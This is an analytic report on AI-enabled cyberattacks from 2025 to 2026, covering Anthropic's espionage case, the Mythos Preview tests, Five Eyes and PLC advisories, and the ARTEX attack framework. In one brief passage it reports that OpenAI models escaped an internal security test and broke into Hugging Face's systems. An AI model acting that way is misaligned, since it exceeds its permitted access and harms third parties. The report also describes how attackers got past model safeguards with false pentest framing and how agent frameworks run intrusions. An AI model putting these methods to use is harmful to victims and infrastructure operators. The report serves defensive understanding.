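These interests are a good reason to discount Anthropic's adjectives and percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened. The report was embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety, since it showed that a false story and some patience could get around its safeguards. Anthropic had also told victims and authorities about the campaign, and they could have contradicted a false account. Its broad account, that Claude did most of the routine work while people made the main decisions, is therefore probably right.

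### Was it the Chinese state?

In November Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but did not explain why. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts had noted a lack of evidence that would allow independent verification. The Chinese embassy in Washington declined to comment, but according to a New York Times headline, China rejected the claim.

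In December, Graham gave three reasons for linking the campaign to China. The network that hid the attackers' traffic contained technical evidence pointing to China, the targets matched those of known Chinese state hackers, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The working hours suggest where the operators were but not who employed them, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The choice of targets is also circumstantial, but it is better evidence of a state because ordinary criminals have less use for government secrets. The technical evidence may well be the strongest, but Anthropic has not published it.

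No security agency appears to have confirmed the attribution in public. The House committee did not cite one in its letter, and none of the agencies responsible for assessing the attack testified at its December hearing. The four witnesses came from Anthropic, Google, a quantum-security company and a venture-capital firm. When a congressman asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham, Anthropic's witness, said he was not familiar with the specifics. He also could not name the part of Homeland Security that had worked with Anthropic when another member wanted to thank it, though he may not have been the person who dealt with the government.

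Some legislators made claims that went beyond the evidence. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, had carefully described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing, Seth Magaziner called it an AI-powered attack by the Chinese government "against our country". Andy Ogles, who chaired the session, thought the operation was meant to undermine the United States. Graham's written statement, however, described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of the companies may have been American, but Anthropic did not say how many.

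The members drew different lessons from the case. Magaziner and other Democrats used it to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Shri Thanedar wanted a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives legal protection to companies that share information about threats and was due to expire at the end of January 2026. Graham asked for stronger channels between AI companies and the government, like those that exist for critical infrastructure. His request follows most directly from the case, because an agency that receives the underlying records can check a company's account even when the public cannot.

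### Why incident reports rarely show that AI caused a trend

Even if fully verified, the campaign would be only one incident, while the agencies mostly forecast trends, such as more frequent or more damaging attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, examines the evidence for such trends. It describes Anthropic's case only briefly, attributes the account to "one AI developer" and does not link the attack to China. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI, but considers it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

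Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Suppose the police record 100 break-ins one year and 130 the next, and an AI company finds that criminals used its model in 20 of the second year's cases. The criminals might have committed those 20 even without AI. AI may also have helped in some of the other 110, through models that the company cannot see. And the true number of break-ins may not have risen at all if victims became better at noticing them.

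Bengio and colleagues assessed several types of attack in this way. Attempts to steal credentials had risen by 23%, and the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families had risen by almost 93%. They thought AI's contribution to both increases was limited and probably secondary to other factors, though some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. They were more confident about AI's role in phishing, because AI can clearly do the work and several sources had reported attackers using it. They concluded that incident reports "rarely allow for confident attribution".

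Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager in GTG-1002's campaign. A government that can afford ten hackers might have run the same campaign without AI, in which case Claude saved it money but added no victims. Or those hackers may have been busy with other targets, in which case none of the 30 attempts would have happened without Claude. Anthropic's records cannot show which is true, because they cover only what the group did with Claude.

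The number of such reports is not a reliable guide either. AI companies now publish them frequently, but a company that expands its search for misuse will find more of it even if attackers have not changed their behavior. It will also miss attackers who stop using its models. Bengio and colleagues note that hackers can work entirely offline by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No AI company then has a record of the attack, and investigators have to start from what the victims noticed.

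## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case mostly had Claude run ordinary security tools. By the spring of 2026, the agencies had also begun to worry that models could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the exploits themselves. On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies sent company leaders a joint warning that included the line "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not explain what had convinced them, but much of the likely evidence is public.

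### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and needed no human guidance for nearly all of those the company described in detail.

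Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, automated tests had run a faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

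Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, search their own software with the model, and offered up to $100 million in free use. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and health care. People still had to verify, report and patch the flaws, and this work was now slower than finding them.

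Outsiders could check only some of this. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic kept its description secret and published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the text. The hash lets the company prove later that it had written the description by April, but it is not evidence that the flaw is real.

The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. AISI also placed it inside a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. It completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

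Mythos Preview could not complete a separate simulation that included operational technology. It got stuck in the office systems, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack pumps or valves. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version solved this simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

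The simulations had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once somebody had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### How quickly the NCSC's findings aged

The NCSC had published an article, "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI", on 30 March, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. It drew on the tests in which an attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months earlier, but no public model had finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing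 several processes at once.

Those limits could have reassured defenders somewhat in March. By mid-April they mostly no longer could, although the NCSC's statement about public models was still literally true because Mythos Preview was not public.

AISI's estimates of the pace also soon became outdated. It measures progress by how long a human would need to do the tasks that a model can do. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised that to every 4.7 months. Those rates imply nearly threefold and nearly sixfold gains in a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though two models are too few to show whether the trend itself had changed.

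The NCSC's Horne wrote that frontier AI would make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, but that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers also used such tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

### Why finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and running an intrusion are different tasks, and a model can improve at one much faster than at the others.

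A model finds flaws by reading code and looking for places where unexpected input makes the program misbehave. At that point, it can often show only that the program crashes. An exploit has to control the misbehaviour precisely enough to make the program carry out the attacker's instructions, despite defences designed to prevent this. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own tests, therefore distinguishes between showing that a bug exists and showing that an attacker could do harm with it. An intrusion requires dozens of further steps across many machines, preferably undetected. It may not need a new flaw, since a stolen password often works just as well.

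Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. In one test that Cheng and colleagues describe, models had two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working exploit, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded with 15. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

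The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

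Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both matter a great deal to a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read.

Intrusions are difficult in a different way because small errors add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and the attacker gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 96% of steps will finish about 27% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 98% will finish about 52%. Real models can retry, so this is only a rough picture, but it helps explain how a modest improvement could take Mythos Preview from three completed attacks in ten to six. In a defended network, the risk of detection also adds up, because every step is another chance to trigger an alarm.

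### What the agencies told boards

Canada's Cyber Centre published the June warning under a title that ended "why leaders must act now". The six signatories were the heads of the national cyber-security centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and two American officials. The Americans were David Imbordino of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA.

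The famous line about months is ambiguous. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, it follows a sentence predicting that frontier models would exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, which suggests a forecast about models. Near the end, however, the signatories wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", a more modest claim about how often a company should review its plans. The Australian Signals Directorate, the parent of Australia's cyber-security centre, chose this claim to repeat in the introduction to its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

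Journalists interpreted the line differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would be publicly available within months. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, went further than the agencies had. The agencies wrote that breaches "will occur", which is true of any year, and urged companies to prepare so that a breach would not become a crisis.

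The weaknesses that the agencies listed were familiar ones:

- systems that companies expose to the internet without needing to
- slow patching, especially of operational systems with long update cycles
- old systems that their makers no longer support
- loose control over who can reach critical systems
- response plans that nobody has tested

The signatories admitted that the remedies were "not new". They argued that AI had made them urgent by speeding up exploitation.

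The agencies wanted boards to treat cyber risk as a business risk and their own responsibility, give security chiefs authority and resources, and reconsider old trade-offs, such as keeping an unsupported system because replacing it would interrupt production. They also wanted directors to find out whether their companies' protections work under pressure. A company may have backups, for example, but never have tried to restore its billing system from them. Finally, the agencies wanted companies to use AI for defence and software suppliers to make products secure from the start.

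The joint statement barely covered deception and did not mention phishing or cloned voices, although the NCSC had made social engineering central to its 2024 forecast. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own statement, which covered both. The centre also wrote that AI had in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours, a figure absent from the joint statement.

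### Kimi K3 and the limits of restricted access

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it could not stop others from building similar models. In May and June it expected comparable models to become common within six to twelve months. The time that restricted access gives defenders depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, because a company cannot take back weights it has published.

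Governments soon had a chance to measure the gap, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights came out. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

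| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | Kimi K3 (open-weight, July) | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | Not stated | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

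Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leaders, but it did take over the whole network once. Three months earlier, only Mythos Preview had managed that. In the other test, Kimi K3 could not write a single exploit of the most severe kind against the well-protected engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The network was a much easier target, and its designers had deliberately included an attack path of the kind a weakly defended company might have by accident.

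AISI's earlier results suggest roughly how far the open-weight models lagged. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so on this test the open-weight models were about five months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. Yet GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on the network where Opus 4.6 had reached step 16. The lag evidently depends on the test. It was longer for writing severe exploits, where Kimi K3 in July had not matched what Mythos Preview could do in April. AISI's wider analysis, summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that the gap had shrunk during the year.

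For a criminal, the practical gap may be smaller than the table suggests. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers have to get past them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3 is so large that it needs expensive hardware, which most criminals would have to rent.

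Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported. Restricted access therefore seems to give defenders between a few months and a year, depending on the ability. Software makers with access can do a lot in that time, as the 10,000 flaws show. Their customers benefit only if they install the patches, and a water company that takes a year to update its control systems could easily miss the whole period.

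Restrictions can also shut out defenders. On 12 June Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. Ten days later, those countries' agencies urged companies to use AI in their defence.

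The lag may also depend on how much foreign developers can learn from American models. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were copying US models on an industrial scale by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). If the agencies are right, keeping a model from the public protects defenders partly because the model is then harder to copy.

### A warning without evidence or probabilities

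The June statement is weak as a forecast. It cites no incident, test or model, and its prediction about industry expectations does not specify whose expectations or what would count as exceeding them.

The warning also contains no probability words, although the governments of its British and American signatories have official scales for them. The scales differ, so the six agencies might have struggled to agree on a phrase. The warning also sets no end date for "months", so if nothing had happened by December, the agencies could have argued that the word covers eleven months too.

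The six signatories did not all know the models equally well, so their joint warning does not amount to six independent assessments. Canada's Cyber Centre took part in Project Glasswing, and Britain had AISI's tests. CISA, which had lost a third of its staff since January 2025, had received full access to Mythos only about two weeks before the warning, according to Gizmodo.

The agencies could easily have supplied some of the missing evidence. AISI had already published its results, and New Zealand's agency had named Claude Mythos Preview in its own guidance. Three weeks before the statement, Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reported that Google had disrupted a campaign that used a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The agencies could also have made a forecast that people could check, such as the probability that an open-weight model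 would take over AISI's simulated network by the end of the year. Kimi K3 would have resolved that forecast within five weeks of the statement.

The case for warning early is that defenders are slow. Suppose criminals will have a dangerous model in six months, and a company needs eighteen months to replace a vulnerable system. If it starts now, it will be exposed for twelve months. If it waits for a widely reported attack in month eight, it will be exposed for twenty. An agency that holds its warning until the incident figures rise will be too late for the companies that most need it. A false alarm would do relatively little harm, because the agencies were asking for measures that companies should have taken anyway. But boards that hear "act now" every few months may stop listening.

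The statement has been more accurate about models than about attacks. As CyberScoop interpreted it, the statement came true almost immediately, because by late July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had all taken over the simulated network. But by November experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks. Companies had good reason to follow the advice in June and still do, but they should not treat "months" as an estimate of when an attack would come.

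### The companies' letter of August

On 27 August more than 100 companies signed a similar appeal, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, security firms and major banks. TechInformed put the total at more than 150, perhaps because organisations could add their names later.

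The companies asked for more than the agencies had. They said every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident and let only critical business operations take precedence. They asked governments to pay for defence at hospitals, water utilities and other services that cannot afford it, and to widen access to defensive AI. They also asked AI companies to provide models, training and "significant funding". A small water utility, for example, may accept all the agencies' advice but have nobody to carry it out. These requests address that problem, which the June statement largely left to boards.

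However, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and specified no investments. A promise of even a few million dollars for named utilities would have made the letter more convincing.

Many of the signatories also had something to sell. TechInformed found that 1Password, which makes password software, linked the appeal to its own integrations with AI products. AI companies can also sell protection against a danger that their own research helps to create. In *The Defender's Window*, published shortly before the letter, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman urged companies to give their security teams an AI agent. He recommended several OpenAI products, but added that competitors' tools would do and that speed mattered more than the choice of tool.

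OpenAI had a particular reason to change the subject. In July its models had escaped an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that also signed the letter. OpenAI published its full technical report on the incident the day before the letter. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* said the company was perhaps more directly responsible than anyone for the change in the threat. But the break-in was also better evidence for the letter's argument than anything in the June statement, because the models had attacked a real company's production systems.

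## The August 2026 advisory on industrial controllers

On 19 August, two months after the Five Eyes statement, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a much more specific warning. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), their joint advisory, reported that hackers were using AI-written programs to probe a widely used family of industrial controllers in the United States. If the agencies are right, hackers had started using AI against old infrastructure technology by the summer of 2026, although the NCSC had forecast this for 2028.

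### What a controller does

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs a machine or an industrial process. It reads sensors and switches equipment on or off according to rules written by an engineer. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* lists assembly lines, water treatment, power grids, traffic lights and lifts among its uses.

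At a pumping station, the controller's rules might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below two metres, stop it at four and sound an alarm at five. Engineers often write these rules in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. Control room staff monitor the process on screens that show readings from the controller. An intruder who can change the rules can make the tank overflow, and one who can also falsify the readings can keep the staff from noticing.

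The hackers targeted five lines of Siemens controllers, from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, including versions that handle safety functions. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies added that arms manufacturers also use S7 controllers and could become targets.

### What the agencies saw and what they feared

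According to the five agencies, the hackers used public scanning services, which catalogue devices connected to the internet, to find controllers that ran outdated software or had little protection. They then connected to these controllers with programs written with the help of AI. The programs relied on a free software library that handles communication with Siemens controllers, so AI had to supply only the code around it. The hackers also used AI to revise their programs quickly.

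The agencies said these programs were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Many plants run software that regularly requests readings from each controller. A hostile program that sends the same requests in the same format looks much the same in network records, so a security team may mistake it for one of the plant's own tools. But the hackers' programs could also change a controller's data and logic.

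The agencies judged that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to develop capabilities and prepare for disruption. They did not specify whether they were using "likely" as the ODNI scale defines it. They warned that stopped production, injuries, broken equipment and knock-on failures at other companies "could" happen, but did not report that any had.

The agencies did not identify an attacker or a victim. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not reply in time for publication.

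The agencies did not make clear whether the hackers had already changed data on working controllers. They listed both reading and writing data among the things the hackers were already doing, but elsewhere described writing as something the hackers were preparing for. The difference matters because reading a tank's level does no harm by itself, whereas writing a new level at which the pump should start is interference. The hackers may have written data only to equipment used for testing, or made harmless changes to working controllers.

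Siemens was calmer than the agencies, calling the danger a "potential active threat" in its security bulletin where they had called it "not a theoretical risk". A Siemens spokesperson quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (2026) said the company had not identified "increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products. Siemens told Smart Industry that the hackers were using new techniques on controllers that customers might have misconfigured or operated insecurely. A spokesman confirmed that these techniques included AI-generated code.

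Siemens has a commercial reason to stress its customers' mistakes, but the agencies also mentioned known vulnerabilities and poor configuration, so the two accounts are compatible. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two industry groups in technology and food, told Cybersecurity Dive that the groups' members had not reported any specific attacks. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because a controller keeps working normally while someone reads data from it, and its owner may never notice.

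The agencies had good reason to fear physical disruption, because other recent attacks had caused it. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI and EPA notice of 30 July, reported attacks on water utilities in at least seven states. The attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers made by Rockwell Automation, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). American officials suspected Iran, but Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear whether the same groups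 were behind the Siemens activity.

### Why plants are hard to defend

A controller may run for decades, often long after its maker has stopped issuing patches. Installing a patch may require a shutdown, and a faulty patch could make a pump or valve malfunction. The agencies therefore advised companies to test each update away from the working plant first, but a small utility without spare equipment may be unable to do so. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review that also covers AI installed by operators in their own plants, lists continuous operation, old systems and short testing windows among the constraints that security research tends to overlook.

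Many controllers also cannot check whether a command comes from an engineer or an intruder. Braley pointed out that they use old communication protocols that often lack authentication or encryption. Engineers designed these protocols for closed networks, where anyone who could reach a controller was presumably on the staff. If such a controller is connected to the internet, an attacker may not need a software flaw. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* therefore said there was no single patch "because there is no single flaw".

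Most of these controllers do not need to be connected directly to the internet, but often are for convenience. For instance, a contractor who wants to check a remote pumping station without driving to it may install a cellular modem and never tell the owner. The FBI and EPA found that several victims of the July attacks had similar network setups provided by third parties, so a method that worked on one customer could work on others.

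The day after the Siemens advisory, the scanning company Modat found 7,435 exposed S7 services in 77 countries, six of them on safety controllers (*Thousands of Siemens PLCs Are Listening. So Are Threat Actors*, 2026). The count does not show how many were easy to break into. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts across all kinds of industrial systems in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024, so years of official warnings have evidently not reduced the number.

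### Did AI make the difference?

The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build tools for attacking industrial systems. They did not give a measurement, such as how long the hackers took, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

Investigators can look in the code for clues that a language model helped write it. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* examined malware apparently meant to sabotage Israeli water plants. The malware referred to configuration files with names such as "ChlorineControl", which match no known system and resemble what a language model might suggest. But a person who had never seen a water plant might invent similar names, and a careful attacker can remove such traces.

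An attacker's working files are better evidence. According to Claw Times, the industrial-security firm Dragos studied more than 350 files from a campaign that included an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026. Most were AI-generated attack scripts, and Dragos concluded that Claude had carried out most of the technical work. An AI company's own records can also establish whether attackers used AI, as could intercepted messages, which the NSA is well placed to collect. The agencies may have had any of this evidence. Their remark that the hackers revised code rapidly suggests that the agencies had seen several versions of the same tool, though they did not say so.

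The claim that these hackers used AI is easy to believe because so many programmers use it. For the same reason, readers learn little from the claim. It matters more whether the hackers could have done the same work without AI.

Attackers probably could have carried out crude attacks without AI. They can lock a utility out of its own controller with little more than an internet connection if the device has a weak password or none, and the FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their account of the July attacks. An Iranian-affiliated group had also found a way to do more sophisticated damage. The FBI, CISA, the NSA and other agencies described it in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they updated in July. They reported that the group connected to controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, then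 copied and altered the control logic, in some cases disabling alarms and emergency shutdowns. The agencies thought the group had escalated its attacks mainly because of hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. A rise in attacks on controllers in 2026 could therefore have more to do with war than with AI.

AI may matter more for hackers who can program but know little about industrial equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and was now time. Frank Balonis of the security vendor Kiteworks told Smart Industry that hackers had targeted Siemens controllers for years but could now build reconnaissance tools much faster. Both men work for companies that sell security, but their argument fits the advisory. With a ready-made library and a model to write the remaining code, a hacker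 can adapt one tool to several types of controller without learning each in depth.

The ZionSiphon malware shows that AI does not always make up for missing knowledge. CyberScoop reported that its developers appeared to have used AI, but the code did not work. In *ZionSiphon*, an analysis for Dragos, Wylie concluded that the malware had malicious intent but could not affect a real plant. The hackers in the Siemens case seem to have been more careful. By testing their programs on particular models of controller, they could find and fix the kind of mistakes that ruined ZionSiphon. They would still have to learn which value in a given plant's controller sets the chlorine dose and which counts operating hours. They could find out by reading from the controller for weeks. Proctor called this reading "the first half of an effects operation" and thought the second half would take little effort.

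### How the advised measures work in a plant

A water company with several pumping stations would have to start with an inventory, because it cannot protect a controller it does not know about. The inventory should include modems that contractors installed, and the company should ask those contractors to follow the same advice.

Next, it should take the controllers off the public internet. An engineer working from home would log in to a guarded gateway computer with a password and a second proof of identity, and could reach the pumping station only through that computer. Scanning services would no longer find the controllers, which removes the easiest way in.

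The company also has to separate its office network from the network that runs the pumps. Otherwise an attacker who tricks a billing clerk into giving up a password could reach the pumps from the clerk's computer. The usual design, called segmentation, puts a buffer zone between the two networks, with firewalls that allow only the necessary connections. Where the office needs only data, the company can install a one-way gateway, which sends readings out of the plant but blocks incoming commands.

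Access protection limits what an intruder can do if these barriers fail. The company can set a password on each controller, require extra permission for changes, and accept connections only from its engineers' computers. An intruder who takes over one of those computers may still get through. Some controllers have a key switch whose "run" position blocks changes to the program, so even an intruder with the right password cannot alter it over the network. However, somebody has to go to the pumping station and turn the key for every legitimate update.

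Staff should compare the program in the controller with a trusted copy before switching the controller to "run", or they may lock in an attacker's changes. The comparison can reveal sabotage that operators cannot see on their screens. At one American victim of the Iranian-affiliated group, the altered program kept the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The FBI and EPA also advised checking backups before restoring them, since a backup made after the intrusion may contain the same malicious logic.

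Monitoring is in one respect easier in a plant than in an office, because controllers mostly exchange the same messages with the same machines every day. Someone watching the network can easily notice a connection from an unfamiliar computer at night or a change without a work order. Even a program disguised as a monitoring tool may be noticed if it runs on the wrong machine.

The last measure is to practise running the plant by hand. Staff who can open valves and start pumps on site can keep water flowing while they repair a controller. The FBI and EPA found that how badly the July attacks affected a utility depended partly on its ability to switch to manual operation. According to Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026), some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period. A company that has cut its staff because the controllers do most of the work may have too few people to run every pumping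 station by hand at once.

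## ARTEX: an open-source attack agent in the hands of states and criminals

In the Siemens case, hackers used AI to write their tools. By the autumn of 2026, many hackers were also using AI agents to choose and run the tools. The best known of these agent systems is ARTEX, a free program that spies and criminals began using within weeks of its release. CISA calls such programs agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs), software in which language-model agents plan and carry out several stages of an intrusion. ARTEX's users could download it instead of building their own framework, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to do.

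### How ARTEX works

In July 2026, a developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), the developer is a Chinese security engineer who offered ARTEX as a penetration-testing tool and warned users not to try it on live websites. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that hackers have misused ARTEX since at least August.

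IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises a study of ARTEX's design by the security company Wiz. The operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent chooses the next step, and worker agents carry it out with ordinary security tools. Every result goes into a shared record of the target's systems and weaknesses. At a water company, for example, one worker might find a forgotten supplier portal while another finds a password in a public file. With both findings in the record, the planner can tell a third worker to try the password on the portal.

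ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. On the attackers' installations that the FBI describes, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones. They were capable enough, cost little and had no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing. In 2025 Anthropic could disrupt a campaign by banning the accounts behind it, but an ARTEX user who loses access to one model can connect another.

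The design lets one person pursue many targets because the agents need little attention. Suppose an intrusion takes three hours, but a supervisor spends only ten minutes of that time reading results and making decisions. The supervisor could then keep 18 intrusions going at once, compared with one for someone working by hand.

Attackers also lose less time on each failure, so they can make more attempts. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, a hacker who can make ten attempts a month will usually get nothing, but one who can make 500 will get into about ten organisations. Attackers can therefore try systems that previously did not justify a skilled person's time. The FBI found that ARTEX was particularly good at exploiting these systems, including partner portals, staff applications and old services that get less attention than a company's main website.

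### The South Korean bank breaches

ARTEX became widely known when attackers stole customer data from South Korean banks in late September and early October. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reported on 5 October that AI-powered attacks had hit seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reported that investigators had found traces of ARTEX. Shinhan Bank had about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, so more than half of the 67,000 must have been customers of the other four firms.

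By 14 October the Financial Services Commission, the country's regulator, had counted 16 firms hit and about 100,000 records exposed in suspected AI-agent attacks, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). Regulators had also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed. In November the commission reported 40 leaks at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The November figures cover data leaks in general, some of which may be unrelated to ARTEX.

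On 13 November the FBI still gave the figure of 67,000 people. It may have counted only the cases most clearly linked to ARTEX, or it may have relied on early press reports.

Accounts of what leaked are also hard to reconcile. In November the commission said the records did not include names, national identification numbers or account numbers that could enable illegal transactions. But Shinhan had said its customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed, and Park's October report listed names and resident registration numbers among the leaked data. Perhaps the commission meant that no leak contained the full combination a thief would need.

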